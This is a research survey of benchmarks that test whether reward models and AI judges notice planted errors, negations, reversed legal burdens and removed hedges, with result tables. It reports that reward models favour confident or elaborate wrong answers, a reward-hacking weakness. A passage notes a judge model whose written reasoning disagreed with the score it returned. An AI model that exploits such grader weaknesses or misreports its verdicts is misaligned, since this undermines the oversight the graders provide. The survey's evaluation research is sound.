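*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with a corrupted answer to the same question. For factual chat questions, GPT-4o wrote the correct answer. The researchers then showed it 23 worked examples of inserting one error into a sentence and had it do the same to its own answer. People checked both versions, and fewer than 200 of the 519 questions were kept. The worked examples printed in the paper mostly swap a name or add a false item, such as crediting relativity to Isaac Newton or placing part of the Amazon rainforest in Mexico, and none negates a claim.

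The paper's main example is a true minimal pair. The correct answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding the padding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

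Paired accuracy counts the first of these comparisons as a success, although a gap of 0.01 is almost a tie.

To separate the effects of errors and style, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write each answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They paired every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons for each prompt. Both answers have the same style in the three "Normal" comparisons. The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the three "Easy" comparisons and less elaborate in the three "Hard" ones.

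Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average over the whole grid in 2024, at 70.1%. The table shows its results alongside the Hard results that Liu, Bo and colleagues measured in 2026 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model from the same family. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Type of prompt | Easy, 2024 leader | Normal, 2024 leader | Hard, 2024 leader | Hard, newer model |
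|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 55.0 |
| Maths | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 62.5 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 51.9 |
| Safe request, should answer | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 79.2 |
| Harmful request, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.5 |

The 2024 leader's Hard results average 46.6% when chat, maths, code and safety count equally. This figure is for one model, although the paper's abstract presents it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. Hard averages among the top 20 models ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%.

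In the chat row, when the styles matched, the 2024 leader gave the answer with the planted error the lower reward in four pairs out of five. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the same model gave it the higher reward about two times in three. So the error usually lowered the reward, but often by less than the more elaborate style raised it.

A bias toward shorter or plainer answers can also produce a high Hard score. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that also served as a reward model, got 80.3% on Hard chat pairs and only 72.9% on Easy ones, which suggests that it had this bias. The Normal score is a better guide to whether a reward model notices errors, but style can affect it too. Among the detailed plain-text chat answers, wrong ones averaged 406 tokens and right ones 351, so a preference for length would still favour the wrong answer.

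The maths and code pairs are further from minimal edits. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Some of the wrong answers break an explicit rule. One prompt requires a program to round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14, and the detailed version of the answer includes the false claim that this "matches the requirement". On code pairs with matched styles, the 2024 leader did only slightly better than chance.

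#### RM-Bench scores in 2026

The newer Skywork model does much better than the 2024 leader when style favours the wrong answer. Liu, Bo and colleagues give its Hard average as 69.4%, but they weight each prompt equally, and a third of the prompts are about safety, where scores are high. Weighting the four domains equally, as in the original paper, gives 64.5%, compared with 46.6% for the 2024 leader. The comparison is approximate, but for the three models tested in both papers, the Hard scores differ by less than six points in chat, maths and code.

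Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, report that STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B scored higher over the whole grid, at 75.7%. This generative reward model reads both answers together and writes a rubric and a verdict on each criterion before choosing. It scored 71.2% on chat, 73.4% on maths, 64.2% on code and 93.9% on safety. Among the reward models in the same table that give each answer a single number, the best scored 68.3% overall. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 72.5%.

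These scores show that recent open reward models still choose many wrong answers when style favors the wrong answer. They don't measure the limit of what graders can do, because neither paper tests a frontier model from 2026 on RM-Bench, and the table with STEP-GRM leaves out the newer Skywork models.

#### Rewards from a model's own probabilities

Some models on RM-Bench have no separate reward head. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model π on preferences directly, and we can then calculate a reward from how much more probable an answer is under π than under a reference model π₀. For comparing answers to one prompt, the reward is proportional to

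log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = Σ log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t))

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the answer, and y_<t is everything before that token. In a minimal pair, every token before the edit contributes the same amount to both rewards and cancels. The reward gap comes entirely from the edited word and what follows it. In an ordinary reward model, the edit has to affect the final hidden state before it can change the score.

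Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same four sets of preferences. The DPO models ranked 57.5% to 62.1% of pairs correctly, 2.0 to 5.3 percentage points better than the ordinary models. Without the reference model, the DPO models did worse than the ordinary ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the DPO models' small advantage comes from short edits in particular.

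RM-Bench scores are also somewhat related to how well reward models work in training. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of policies trained on the same preference data, compared with 0.21 for an older benchmark, RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Reversed legal burdens and removed hedges

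RewardHackBench comes closer to testing reversals of meaning in prose. Liu, Bo and colleagues built it to test HARVE, a method of editing a reward model's last layer. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs of answers in 13 categories. Two New York lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers for the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one kind of fault while keeping the length, structure and tone, and three law students reviewed the pairs. On average, the faulty answers have about 1% more words than the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing general benchmark.

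Eight open reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters scored the 967 pairs set aside for testing. They preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall, but their results varied widely between categories. In the burden inversion category, the faulty answer puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. In hedge stripping, it drops words such as "likely", "generally" or "in most cases" and presents its conclusions as certain. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good answer.

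| Reward model | Size | Burden reversed | Hedges removed | All 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 88.6 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 87.1 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 100 | 21.4 | 74.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 100 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 100 | 57.1 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 100 | 62.9 | 84.1 |
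| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 100 | 40.0 | 71.8 |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 100 | 77.1 | 79.9 |

On average, the eight models preferred the good answer in 97.0% of pairs with reversed burdens and 60.0% of pairs with removed hedges. GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred it in every pair with a reversed burden but in only about 21% of pairs with removed hedges, where it usually preferred the overconfident answer. A test that combined the two kinds of edit would give this model a middling score and hide the difference. The difference is too large to be sampling error, because each category has 70 pairs, and a perfect score on 70 pairs is compatible with a true rate as low as about 95%, but not with one near 21%.

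Reward models probably do badly on hedge stripping because removing a hedge makes an answer sound more confident, and they tend to prefer confident answers. Reversing a burden doesn't give an answer that advantage. Model size doesn't explain the results, since the 0.6B model handled hedges better than both 8B models.

The perfect scores on burdens are less conclusive than they look, because the faulty answers keep the original legal standards, citations and final outcome. Suppose an answer says that the landlord must prove the rent was unpaid and that the claim fails for lack of proof. If the edit says that the tenant must prove payment but keeps the conclusion, the reasoning no longer supports that conclusion. A reward model could score the original higher just because it is consistent, even if the model can't identify who bears the burden in law. The edit also reverses only one step of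 the answer, leaving its advice unchanged.

The rewrites may also have changed more than intended. The paper prints one pair in full, from a category in which the faulty answer cites invented cases. A tenant asks about defences against eviction and the procedural steps to take. The good answer recommends filing a timely response to the court, attending hearings and seeking legal aid. The faulty one adds the false citations but also omits these steps, so a reward model could score it lower without detecting the false citations.

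If the burden pairs contain similar accidental changes, their scores are too high. The hedge pairs seem more closely matched. In 16 or 17 of 20 training pairs with removed hedges, depending on which of two models' tokenisers was used, the answers differed in length by at most five tokens. The same was true of 5 or 6 of 20 pairs in which the faulty answer omits part of a legal test. Reward models also often missed this omission, scoring between 45.7% and 78.6%.

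### Programs with one wrong symbol

A computer can check the effect of a very small edit to code. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, includes pairs of correct and buggy programs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reprints one pair in which the task is to return only the integers in a list. Both programs build the filtered list, but only the correct one returns it. The buggy one returns the original list, which breaks the only requirement even though nearly all the code is the same.

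The leading reward models of 2024 did very well on RewardBench's reasoning category, which combines code and maths and includes these pairs. In the table from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 96.1% on that category but only 53.2% on RM-Bench's code pairs. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 97.3% and 53.1%.

Part of the difference comes from a flaw in RewardBench's maths pairs. Every correct answer puts its final result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong answer puts it under an "# Answer" heading, so a reward model can pick the correct answer from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The category score mixes these pairs with the code pairs, so it doesn't show how well the models detect bugs. RM-Bench's code pairs are also harder because GPT-4o made the mistakes while trying to solve the problem, and because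 the wrong program has the more elaborate presentation in a third of the comparisons.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, and the one closest to inserting a negation. It takes 100 correct answers in each of four domains from a model in training. A fixed rule then edits each answer as little as possible to make it wrong. In programs, it changes one operator or constant, such as replacing "==" (equal to) with "!=" (not equal to). In database queries, it changes one component, such as replacing ascending order with descending. In maths and multiple-choice answers, it replaces the final number or letter. An automatic checker confirms that the edited answer is still valid in form but incorrect.

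The correct version got the highest reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers also added a harmless comment-like line at the start of each answer. In every domain, the error lowered the reward by more than this line did. The experiment is unusual because it measures the effects of an edit that reverses meaning and one that preserves it on the same answers and the same scale.

Still, the result may not carry over to ordinary reward models. The reward here comes from a "distinguisher", a model trained in a game modelled on the Turing test, rather than from a model of people's preferences between answers. In the maths and multiple-choice answers, the edit also leaves the explanation unchanged, so the final answer contradicts the reasoning above it, and the researchers point out that the distinguisher may be reacting to that contradiction. The code and database edits are less open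 to this objection, but a single symbol in a program may affect a reward differently from a "not" in a paragraph of advice. The harmless edits were also a narrow sample, since they all used one fixed line.

### Refusals and compliance

RM-Bench has two sets of answer pairs in which one answer carries out the user's request and the other refuses, so they test a reversal in what an answer does. In one set the right answer complies, as when a user asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3, and in the other it refuses, as when a user asks how to get round a bank's security system.

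The 2024 leader got 93.4% of the first kind and 98.8% of the second right when the styles matched. A refusal is easy to recognise, since it often starts with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". But refusing is right in one set and wrong in the other, so a reward model has to connect the refusal with the request to do well on both. These pairs show that reward models can respond strongly to an answer's overall stance. They are much weaker evidence about small edits, since a refusal and a compliant answer share few words.

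*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested finer distinctions. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each request: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. A partially compliant answer gives general information but doesn't openly refuse or include details the user could act on. Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge scored all five answers. They saw each request with no stated motive, with a harmless motive and with a harmful one. For example, a user might want classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to offend a particular group.

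For 45 harmless-sounding requests, adding a harmful motive reversed most of the reward models' preferences. They favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless and the two kinds of plain refusal when it was harmful. This reversal was in the right direction, and it shows that a change in the prompt can reverse how these models rank answers. But for 440 harmful-sounding requests, two models, QRM-Gemma and Tulu, ranked full compliance highest whatever the motive.

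The reward models also disagreed with people about how to refuse. In a study with 480 participants, people liked partial compliance best of the four kinds of refusal, and it roughly halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. Reward models often ranked it last. One possible reason is that the other refusals are explicit, while partial compliance can look like a vague or incomplete attempt to help. But the five answers also differ in length, tone and content, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the low ranking.

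### How far harmless edits move the reward

A lower reward after a reversal is weak evidence that the reward model detected the change in meaning if harmless edits change the reward just as much. These success rates don't measure how much rewards vary when the meaning stays the same.

Wu and colleagues measured this kind of stability with reWordBench, which consists of RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and automatic translation into Spanish and back. Others use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. A few are meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a buggy one.

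The main measure is how often the reward model still ranks the better answer higher after the change. Most of the changes affect both answers. The researchers chose this measure because even a harmless edit can justify a lower score. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer makes it look worse without changing its meaning, but if both answers have the marks, their order should stay the same.

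Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy after the changes, and some fell below chance on the more adversarial ones. Seven of the models give each answer a numerical score. The most accurate of these seven before a change was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way as a baseline for one trained on paraphrases. The baseline's losses in accuracy were as follows.

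| RewardBench category | Accuracy before changes | Points lost after paraphrasing | Points lost after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Faithful rewording therefore lowered accuracy much less than the other changes did in three of the four categories. But these figures understate how much the rewards move, because accuracy doesn't fall if a paraphrase lowers both answers' rewards by the same amount. Wu and colleagues also looked at the raw rewards and found that some changes moved them a lot but hardly affected which answer ranked higher. This matters for reversals because an answer and its reversed version may have only slightly different rewards to begin with.

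Some of the supposedly harmless changes alter an answer's meaning. Converting an answer to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Another change deletes a random word, as long as an automatic measure rates the new text at least 0.7 similar to the old one. If the deleted word is "not", the text could easily pass this filter, since many reversals barely lower similarity scores. The benchmark would then count ignoring the reversal as correct, even though a reward model ought to notice it. This is unlikely to happen often enough to affect the overall results much, but a test of negation would need a stricter filter.

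RM-Bench allows a rough comparison between the effect of an error and the effect of a harmless rewrite, because its three styles are meant to keep the content the same. For the 2024 leader, changing the style moved the reward more than the error did in many chat pairs. RewardHackBench has no equivalent set of harmless rewrites, so its 100% scores on reversed burdens show that the reward models ranked those pairs correctly, but not how large the gaps were compared with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

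### What the nearest tests show about negation

The results on reversed burdens and single symbols make it unlikely that reward models miss all small changes. But success on a legal burden or a line of code doesn't show how often they notice a single "not" that reverses the advice in a prose answer.

Some experiments insert a "not" but make other changes too. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrites a film review that ends "Recommended for those with an interest in India" so that it ends "Not recommended". It also changes "well crafted" to "poorly crafted" and "good performances" to "poor performances". There is no correct opinion of the film, so a reward model that prefers the positive review hasn't made a mistake. The experiment measures how much reward models favour positive sentiment, not whether they notice that an answer has become false.

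Sentiment could distort a test of negation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines how ten reward models score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Positive words got higher rewards than negative ones, as they should for that prompt. In eight of the ten models, the reward rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

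If a similar preference affects longer answers, a fair test needs both edits that make a sentence more positive and edits that make it more negative. Changing "dogs should not eat chocolate" to "dogs should eat chocolate" makes the sentence false but more positive, so a preference for positive wording would hide part of the penalty for the error. Changing "dogs can eat plain cooked chicken" to "dogs cannot eat plain cooked chicken" makes the sentence false and more negative, so the same preference would make the penalty look larger than it is.

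A fall in reward can also have more than one cause. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks one reward model's score token by token across answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" got the highest final reward. The reward fell when "GA" was added, which changes the answer to Rome, Georgia, and when the wrong nickname was added ("also known as The City of Love"). But adding the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", also lowered the reward at first, and the reward only partly recovered once the nickname was complete. The model tended to score short answers higher, so part of the fall after a wrong addition may have come from the extra words. This is only one question and one model, but it shows why tests should compare a reversed answer with a harmless edit of similar length.

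A useful test would also show whether the fall is large enough to matter. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a stricter comparison. It starts with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, edits the preferred one to get y₊′, and checks whether the reward model's choice changes:

r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋)

For the chocolate question, y₋ might be a true but unhelpful answer, such as "It's best to ask your vet". A reward model could score the reversed answer well below the original but still above y₋. Best-of-N sampling would then return the dangerous advice whenever the samples did not include the correct answer.

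## Tests of AI judges on answers with planted reversals and errors

A reward model outputs only a number, but an AI judge can first write down what it finds. A developer can also give the judge a second answer or a correct one for comparison. These options should make reversals easier to catch. The FBI test, by Doddapaneni and colleagues, measured how much each option helped in 2024. It includes 91 edits that negate a fact. Tests of newer judges use other kinds of reversal, and some have very small samples.

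### How FBI works

The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then make each answer worse in a specified way. The errors fall into 22 categories: six for facts, six for long-form writing, five for following instructions and five for reasoning. In the "opposite fact" category, for example, "will have" becomes "won't have". Seventeen graduate students checked the edits. The final set has 1,884 edits that should lower an answer's score and 516 harmless ones, such as paraphrases.

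GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, under 11 prompts. Five of these contain one answer. With the simplest, the judge gives only a score, and with the second, it writes an explanation first. The other three add a rubric, a single criterion to focus on, or both. For factual questions, the criterion is hallucination, meaning made-up content. Five more prompts contain two answers side by side and follow much the same pattern. The last prompt contains one answer and the unedited original as a reference.

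The table gives the percentage of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed under each prompt. The last column gives the percentage of harmless edits that it wrongly penalised. An edit counts as penalised if the model lowers the score when grading one answer, doesn't call the answers equal when comparing two, or gives less than full marks when grading against a reference.

| Prompt | Opposite facts missed | Wrong names missed | Wrong numbers missed | All factual errors missed | Harmless edits penalised |
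|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, score only | 57 | 67 | 70 | 67 | 17 |
| One answer, explanation | 46 | 51 | 59 | 54 | 29 |
| One answer, rubric | 65 | 67 | 77 | 73 | 4 |
| One answer, criterion | 65 | 66 | 76 | 74 | 4 |
| One answer, criterion and rubric | 69 | 69 | 80 | 76 | 3 |
| Two answers, verdict only | 40 | 41 | 61 | 52 | 7 |
| Two answers, explanation | 57 | 47 | 52 | 46 | 26 |
| Two answers, rules | 65 | 56 | 63 | 63 | 26 |
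| Two answers, criterion | 33 | 31 | 39 | 44 | 29 |
| Two answers, criterion and rules | 27 | 28 | 40 | 42 | 28 |
| One answer with a reference | 0 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 37 |

When GPT-4-Turbo graded answers one at a time, without a reference answer, its miss rate was 11 to 13 percentage points lower for opposite facts than for wrong numbers. The gap between opposite facts and wrong names was 0 to 10 points. Each category has fewer than 100 edits, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

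The averages for all factual errors include answers that have lost an important fact, and GPT-4-Turbo missed 99% of these when it had a rubric. It therefore did better on opposite facts than on factual errors overall under most prompts, but still poorly. When it explained its score and had no reference answer, it gave nearly half of the answers with an opposite fact the same score as the originals. Under the same prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 65% of the opposite facts and Claude 3 Opus missed 81%.

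### Why the mode of judging matters

When GPT-4-Turbo graded a single answer, asking it to explain before giving a score helped it find errors, perhaps because it had to go through the answer's claims first. But it also penalised 29% of harmless edits, up from 17% without the explanation.

When a judge sees two answers side by side, the change is easy to spot, but the judge still has to identify which version is true and treat the difference as important. Telling GPT-4-Turbo to focus on hallucination cut the share of reversed facts it missed from 57% to 33% when it compared two answers, but raised it from 46% to 65% when it graded one answer. This may be because the instruction helps a judge weigh a difference it has already found, but doesn't help it find an error in a single answer.

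The pairwise failures are also milder than the percentages suggest. Under the best pairwise prompt, GPT-4-Turbo chose the original over the version with a negated fact in 66 of 91 cases. It called the two equal in 5 cases, and in the other 20 its verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. It never chose the negated version in both orders under any of the five pairwise prompts, so many of the misses come from the effect of order. Asking for an explanation, rather than only a verdict, doubled the number of inconsistent verdicts from 24 to 48, while ties fell from 12 to 3.

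A reference answer helped most, since the judge only had to spot a contradiction. With one, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to none of the 91 answers with a negated fact. Harshness could partly explain this, since it also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless edits. But it scored 76 of the 91 answers below 8 out of 10, a substantial penalty. It also gave scores below 8 to 47 of the 87 answers with a wrong name and 32 of the 74 with a wrong number.

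References helped much less when the edit broke a rule instead of changing a fact. GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 43% of answers that ignored a required format and 80% of those that broke a required sequence. This is probably because these answers agree with the reference on every fact, and the reference follows the rule without showing that the user required it.

The judge must also use the reference well. Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for grading, gave full marks to 41% of the opposite facts when it had a reference and a general rubric, and to 57% when the rubric was written for the task.

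### Why rubrics made GPT-4-Turbo miss more errors

The rubric results seem surprising because a list of criteria should help a judge find errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make a judge more thorough overall but no better at finding subtle errors.

The results for harmless edits suggest another explanation, that GPT-4-Turbo missed more reversals with the rubric because it lowered scores much less often in general. With the rubric, it lowered the score for 35% of the answers with a negated fact and 4% of those with a harmless edit. With only an explanation, it lowered the score for 53% and 29%. The gap was 31 points with the rubric and 24 without it, so by this rough measure the rubric slightly improved GPT-4-Turbo's ability to tell reversals from harmless changes.

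The coarse grading scale may be part of the reason. The rubric prompts originally allowed only three grades, so an answer with one false sentence could easily keep its top grade. Widening the scale to five grades helped only slightly, so the scale can't explain the whole effect.

The same calculation changes which pairwise prompt looks best. The prompt with a criterion and rules caught 73% of the opposite facts but penalised 28% of the harmless edits, a difference of 45 points. The prompt that asked only for a verdict caught 60% and penalised 7%, a difference of 53 points. A developer who wants to miss the fewest reversals might still prefer the first prompt, but it isn't clearly better at telling the two kinds of edit apart. These comparisons are approximate because the harmless edits come from all four task types, while the opposite facts come only from factual questions.

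### Errors that the explanation names but the score ignores

GPT-4-Turbo sometimes mentioned errors in its explanations without lowering its scores. Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake when an edited answer had kept its score.

Counting errors mentioned in the explanations improved detection only slightly overall, but the gain depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4-Turbo graded single answers with the hallucination criterion, 59 of the 91 negated facts had no effect on the score. The explanation mentioned an error in 23 of those 59 cases, and counting these as detected would cut the share of negated facts missed from 65% to 40%. When the prompt asked for an explanation but left out the criterion, the explanation mentioned an error in only 6 of the 42 missed cases. Counting explanations therefore removes almost all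 of the large difference between the two prompts' scores. The criterion seems to have made the model less likely to lower the score when it found an error.

These counts may be too high because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked whether an explanation reported any error, which might not be the planted one. The researchers also don't report how often the explanations for unedited answers mention a mistake. If the judge made the same complaint about both versions of an answer, the complaint would not be evidence that it had found the edit.

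A stronger model or a reference answer might help when a judge misses an error. If the judge names the error but doesn't penalise it, a developer could instead ask for a list of errors and calculate the score from it by a fixed rule. The developer can't tell from the score alone which failure occurred.

A similar mismatch appeared in a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for testing judges. In early trials on transcripts of AI agents, they found that the model's written reasoning frequently disagreed with the score it returned. They didn't see this in Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or any other model they tested. They don't report how often it happened or whether the reasoning or the score was usually right.

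### Newer judges on reversed logic

The strongest results for newer judges come from short answers compared side by side. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of answers to questions on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the wrong answer in each pair by planting one of four kinds of error, with 523 pairs for each kind.

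One kind of edit is a "logical reversal", which flips a single logical relationship and keeps the wording and tone almost the same. It might swap cause and effect, or turn a necessary condition into a sufficient one, as when "all chocolate contains theobromine" becomes "everything that contains theobromine is chocolate". This is close to a negation, but it may change only one step in the reasoning and leave the final advice the same.

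With the answers in their original order, all seven judges chose the right answer in 507 of the 523 pairs with a logical reversal (97%). At least one judge failed on the other 16, compared with 152 of the 523 pairs with an invented fact, so reversals were among the easier errors to catch.

The 97% is probably too high, because the correct answer always comes first in the original order. A judge that tends to choose the first answer would score better than it should, and some of these judges had that kind of bias. On the 245 pairs where at least one judge had failed, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in both orders only 15% of the time, but these pairs are unusually hard and don't represent the whole set. Li and colleagues also ran every pair in the reverse order, and report that most judges still scored above 90% on most measures for the full set.

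They then made a harder set of 139 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the good answer and one or two true statements to the bad one, while keeping the planted error. The paper doesn't give separate scores for logical reversals on this set, but we can work out a combined score for the 35 reversals and the 35 pairs in which the wrong answer drops its hedges. Averaged over both orders, the judges were right on 64% (GPT-4o-mini) to 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of these 70 pairs. So even fairly recent judges made more mistakes when the answer without the reversal had a small fault, as real answers usually do.

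A judge could pick the right answer without detecting the error, for instance because the wrong answer reads slightly worse. To check for this, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 700 explanations that judges gave for correct verdicts. Claude found that 622 (89%) identified the planted error. A person reviewed 120 of Claude's decisions and disagreed with 10, each time because Claude had rejected an explanation the person thought was good enough. The judges therefore seem to have reached most of their correct verdicts by detecting the error. However, the reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

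### Answers rewritten to break the rubric

The results are worse when a judge has to decide whether a single answer meets a rubric. In the main part of their study, Dev and colleagues ran a "label flip" test on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no labels. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and HarmBench covers harmful content more broadly. GPT-4o mini rewrote each response so that it clearly broke the rubric or deserved the opposite label, while keeping the topic and overall structure. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the rewrites.

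The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. A judge that guessed would give the new correct label half the time. On FORTRESS, the four judges gave it 50% of the time on average, with individual judges ranging from 30% to 70%. On HarmBench, they averaged 63%, with a range of 53% to 80%.

The researchers say they used ten responses from each benchmark, which is too few for these figures to be alarming. A judge that gets 5 out of 10 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. (The HarmBench scores, such as 53.33%, are impossible with ten responses and fit 15 better, but five more responses would hardly change the conclusion.) The test is too small to show which judge is best, or even whether the judges do better than chance on FORTRESS.

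A judge may also score low on this test for reasons other than missing the edits. The score measures whether the judge gave the expected label to the rewritten response, not whether its verdict changed. A judge whose standard of harm differed from the benchmark's would lose points on unchanged responses too. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected label to only 57.5% of the paraphrased responses, even though paraphrasing should not have changed the label. When only the layout changed, the average was between 72.5% and 82.5%.

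Some of the rewrites may also have failed. To turn a safe response into a harmful one, GPT-4o mini has to write harmful content, which developers train it not to do. If a rewrite were too mild to break the rubric, the judge would be right to keep its verdict. The researchers reviewed the rewritten responses and made no changes.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a larger test of the same kind, with a much weaker judge. For each of 493 health conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B graded the two answers separately. It passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of pairs, and did the opposite in 17.8%. It gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

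A judge that passed half of all answers at random would get both answers right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%, so Qwen2.5-7B was detecting some of the difference. But both models are small and old, and some of Mistral-7B's answers probably didn't do what they were meant to. The two answers in each pair were also written separately, so this tests whether the judge applies the criterion, not whether it notices small edits.

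### Edited transcripts of AI agents

Dev and colleagues also edited transcripts of AI agents, which record an agent's messages and actions over several steps. They took 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. One model planned a series of edits that would make the agent break the rubric, and another rewrote the relevant messages. GPT-4o's safety training often limited what it wrote, so people revised at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts.

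GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The researchers also made 16 transcripts that should pass, of which Opus 4.5 judged 15 correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 12. The researchers conclude that Opus tends to miss subtle violations and that Gemini tends to flag acceptable behaviour.

Both conclusions rest on a difference of three transcripts. The plausible range for the true detection rate is about 41% to 89% for Opus and 62% to 98% for the other judges. These results are weak grounds for choosing one judge over another, but they justify a larger test. They also suggest that a judge can catch a violation spread over a long transcript, since the three better judges would be unlikely to get 14 out of 16 by guessing.

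### Planted reversals of opinion

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) includes a better-controlled test of reversals, though the paper is about probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as sentiment in a language model's internal activity. To test whether a sentiment probe also responds to negation, Klein needed pairs of product reviews that express the same opinion with and without a negation. One edit changes "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein used two AI judges, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b, to filter out edits that changed the opinion.

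Klein then tested the judges themselves, using 50 edits per kind of planted error, all of which both judges had already accepted. In one version, gpt-oss-120b changed another phrase to reverse the opinion. The judges saw the original and edited reviews in random order, without knowing which was which or what was supposed to have changed.

In the set of reviews with edited negations, both judges accepted 3 of the 50 reversals, or 6%. In another set, where the earlier edits had added or removed words like "I" and "my", both accepted 4 of 50, or 8%. A single judge accepted between 8% and 16%. Both judges accepted 86% and 92% of the edits when nothing further had changed, so they were not simply rejecting everything on the second look.

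The few reversals that the judges accepted may not be real failures, because in most of them the planted phrase changed one aspect of a mixed review and left the overall opinion the same. The judges were much less reliable when a planted phrase made an opinion stronger or weaker without reversing it. On its own, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of those changes.

Klein compared judges with people on restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had edited the reviews to change what they said about the food or the service, and other workers had labelled the results. In 92% of 529 pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of workers on whether the review's opinion of each aspect had changed. A single worker agreed with the majority of the others about as often. An older judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed in 77% to 84% of cases. It disagreed mostly by reporting changes that the workers didn't see.

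This task was easier than grading an answer to a question. The judges saw both texts and were told to check whether the opinion was the same. They didn't need to know whether the product was any good. The results show that fairly recent judges can detect a reversal when asked to look for one, but they don't show that the reversal would lower a general quality score.

### Negated questions, false documents and other languages

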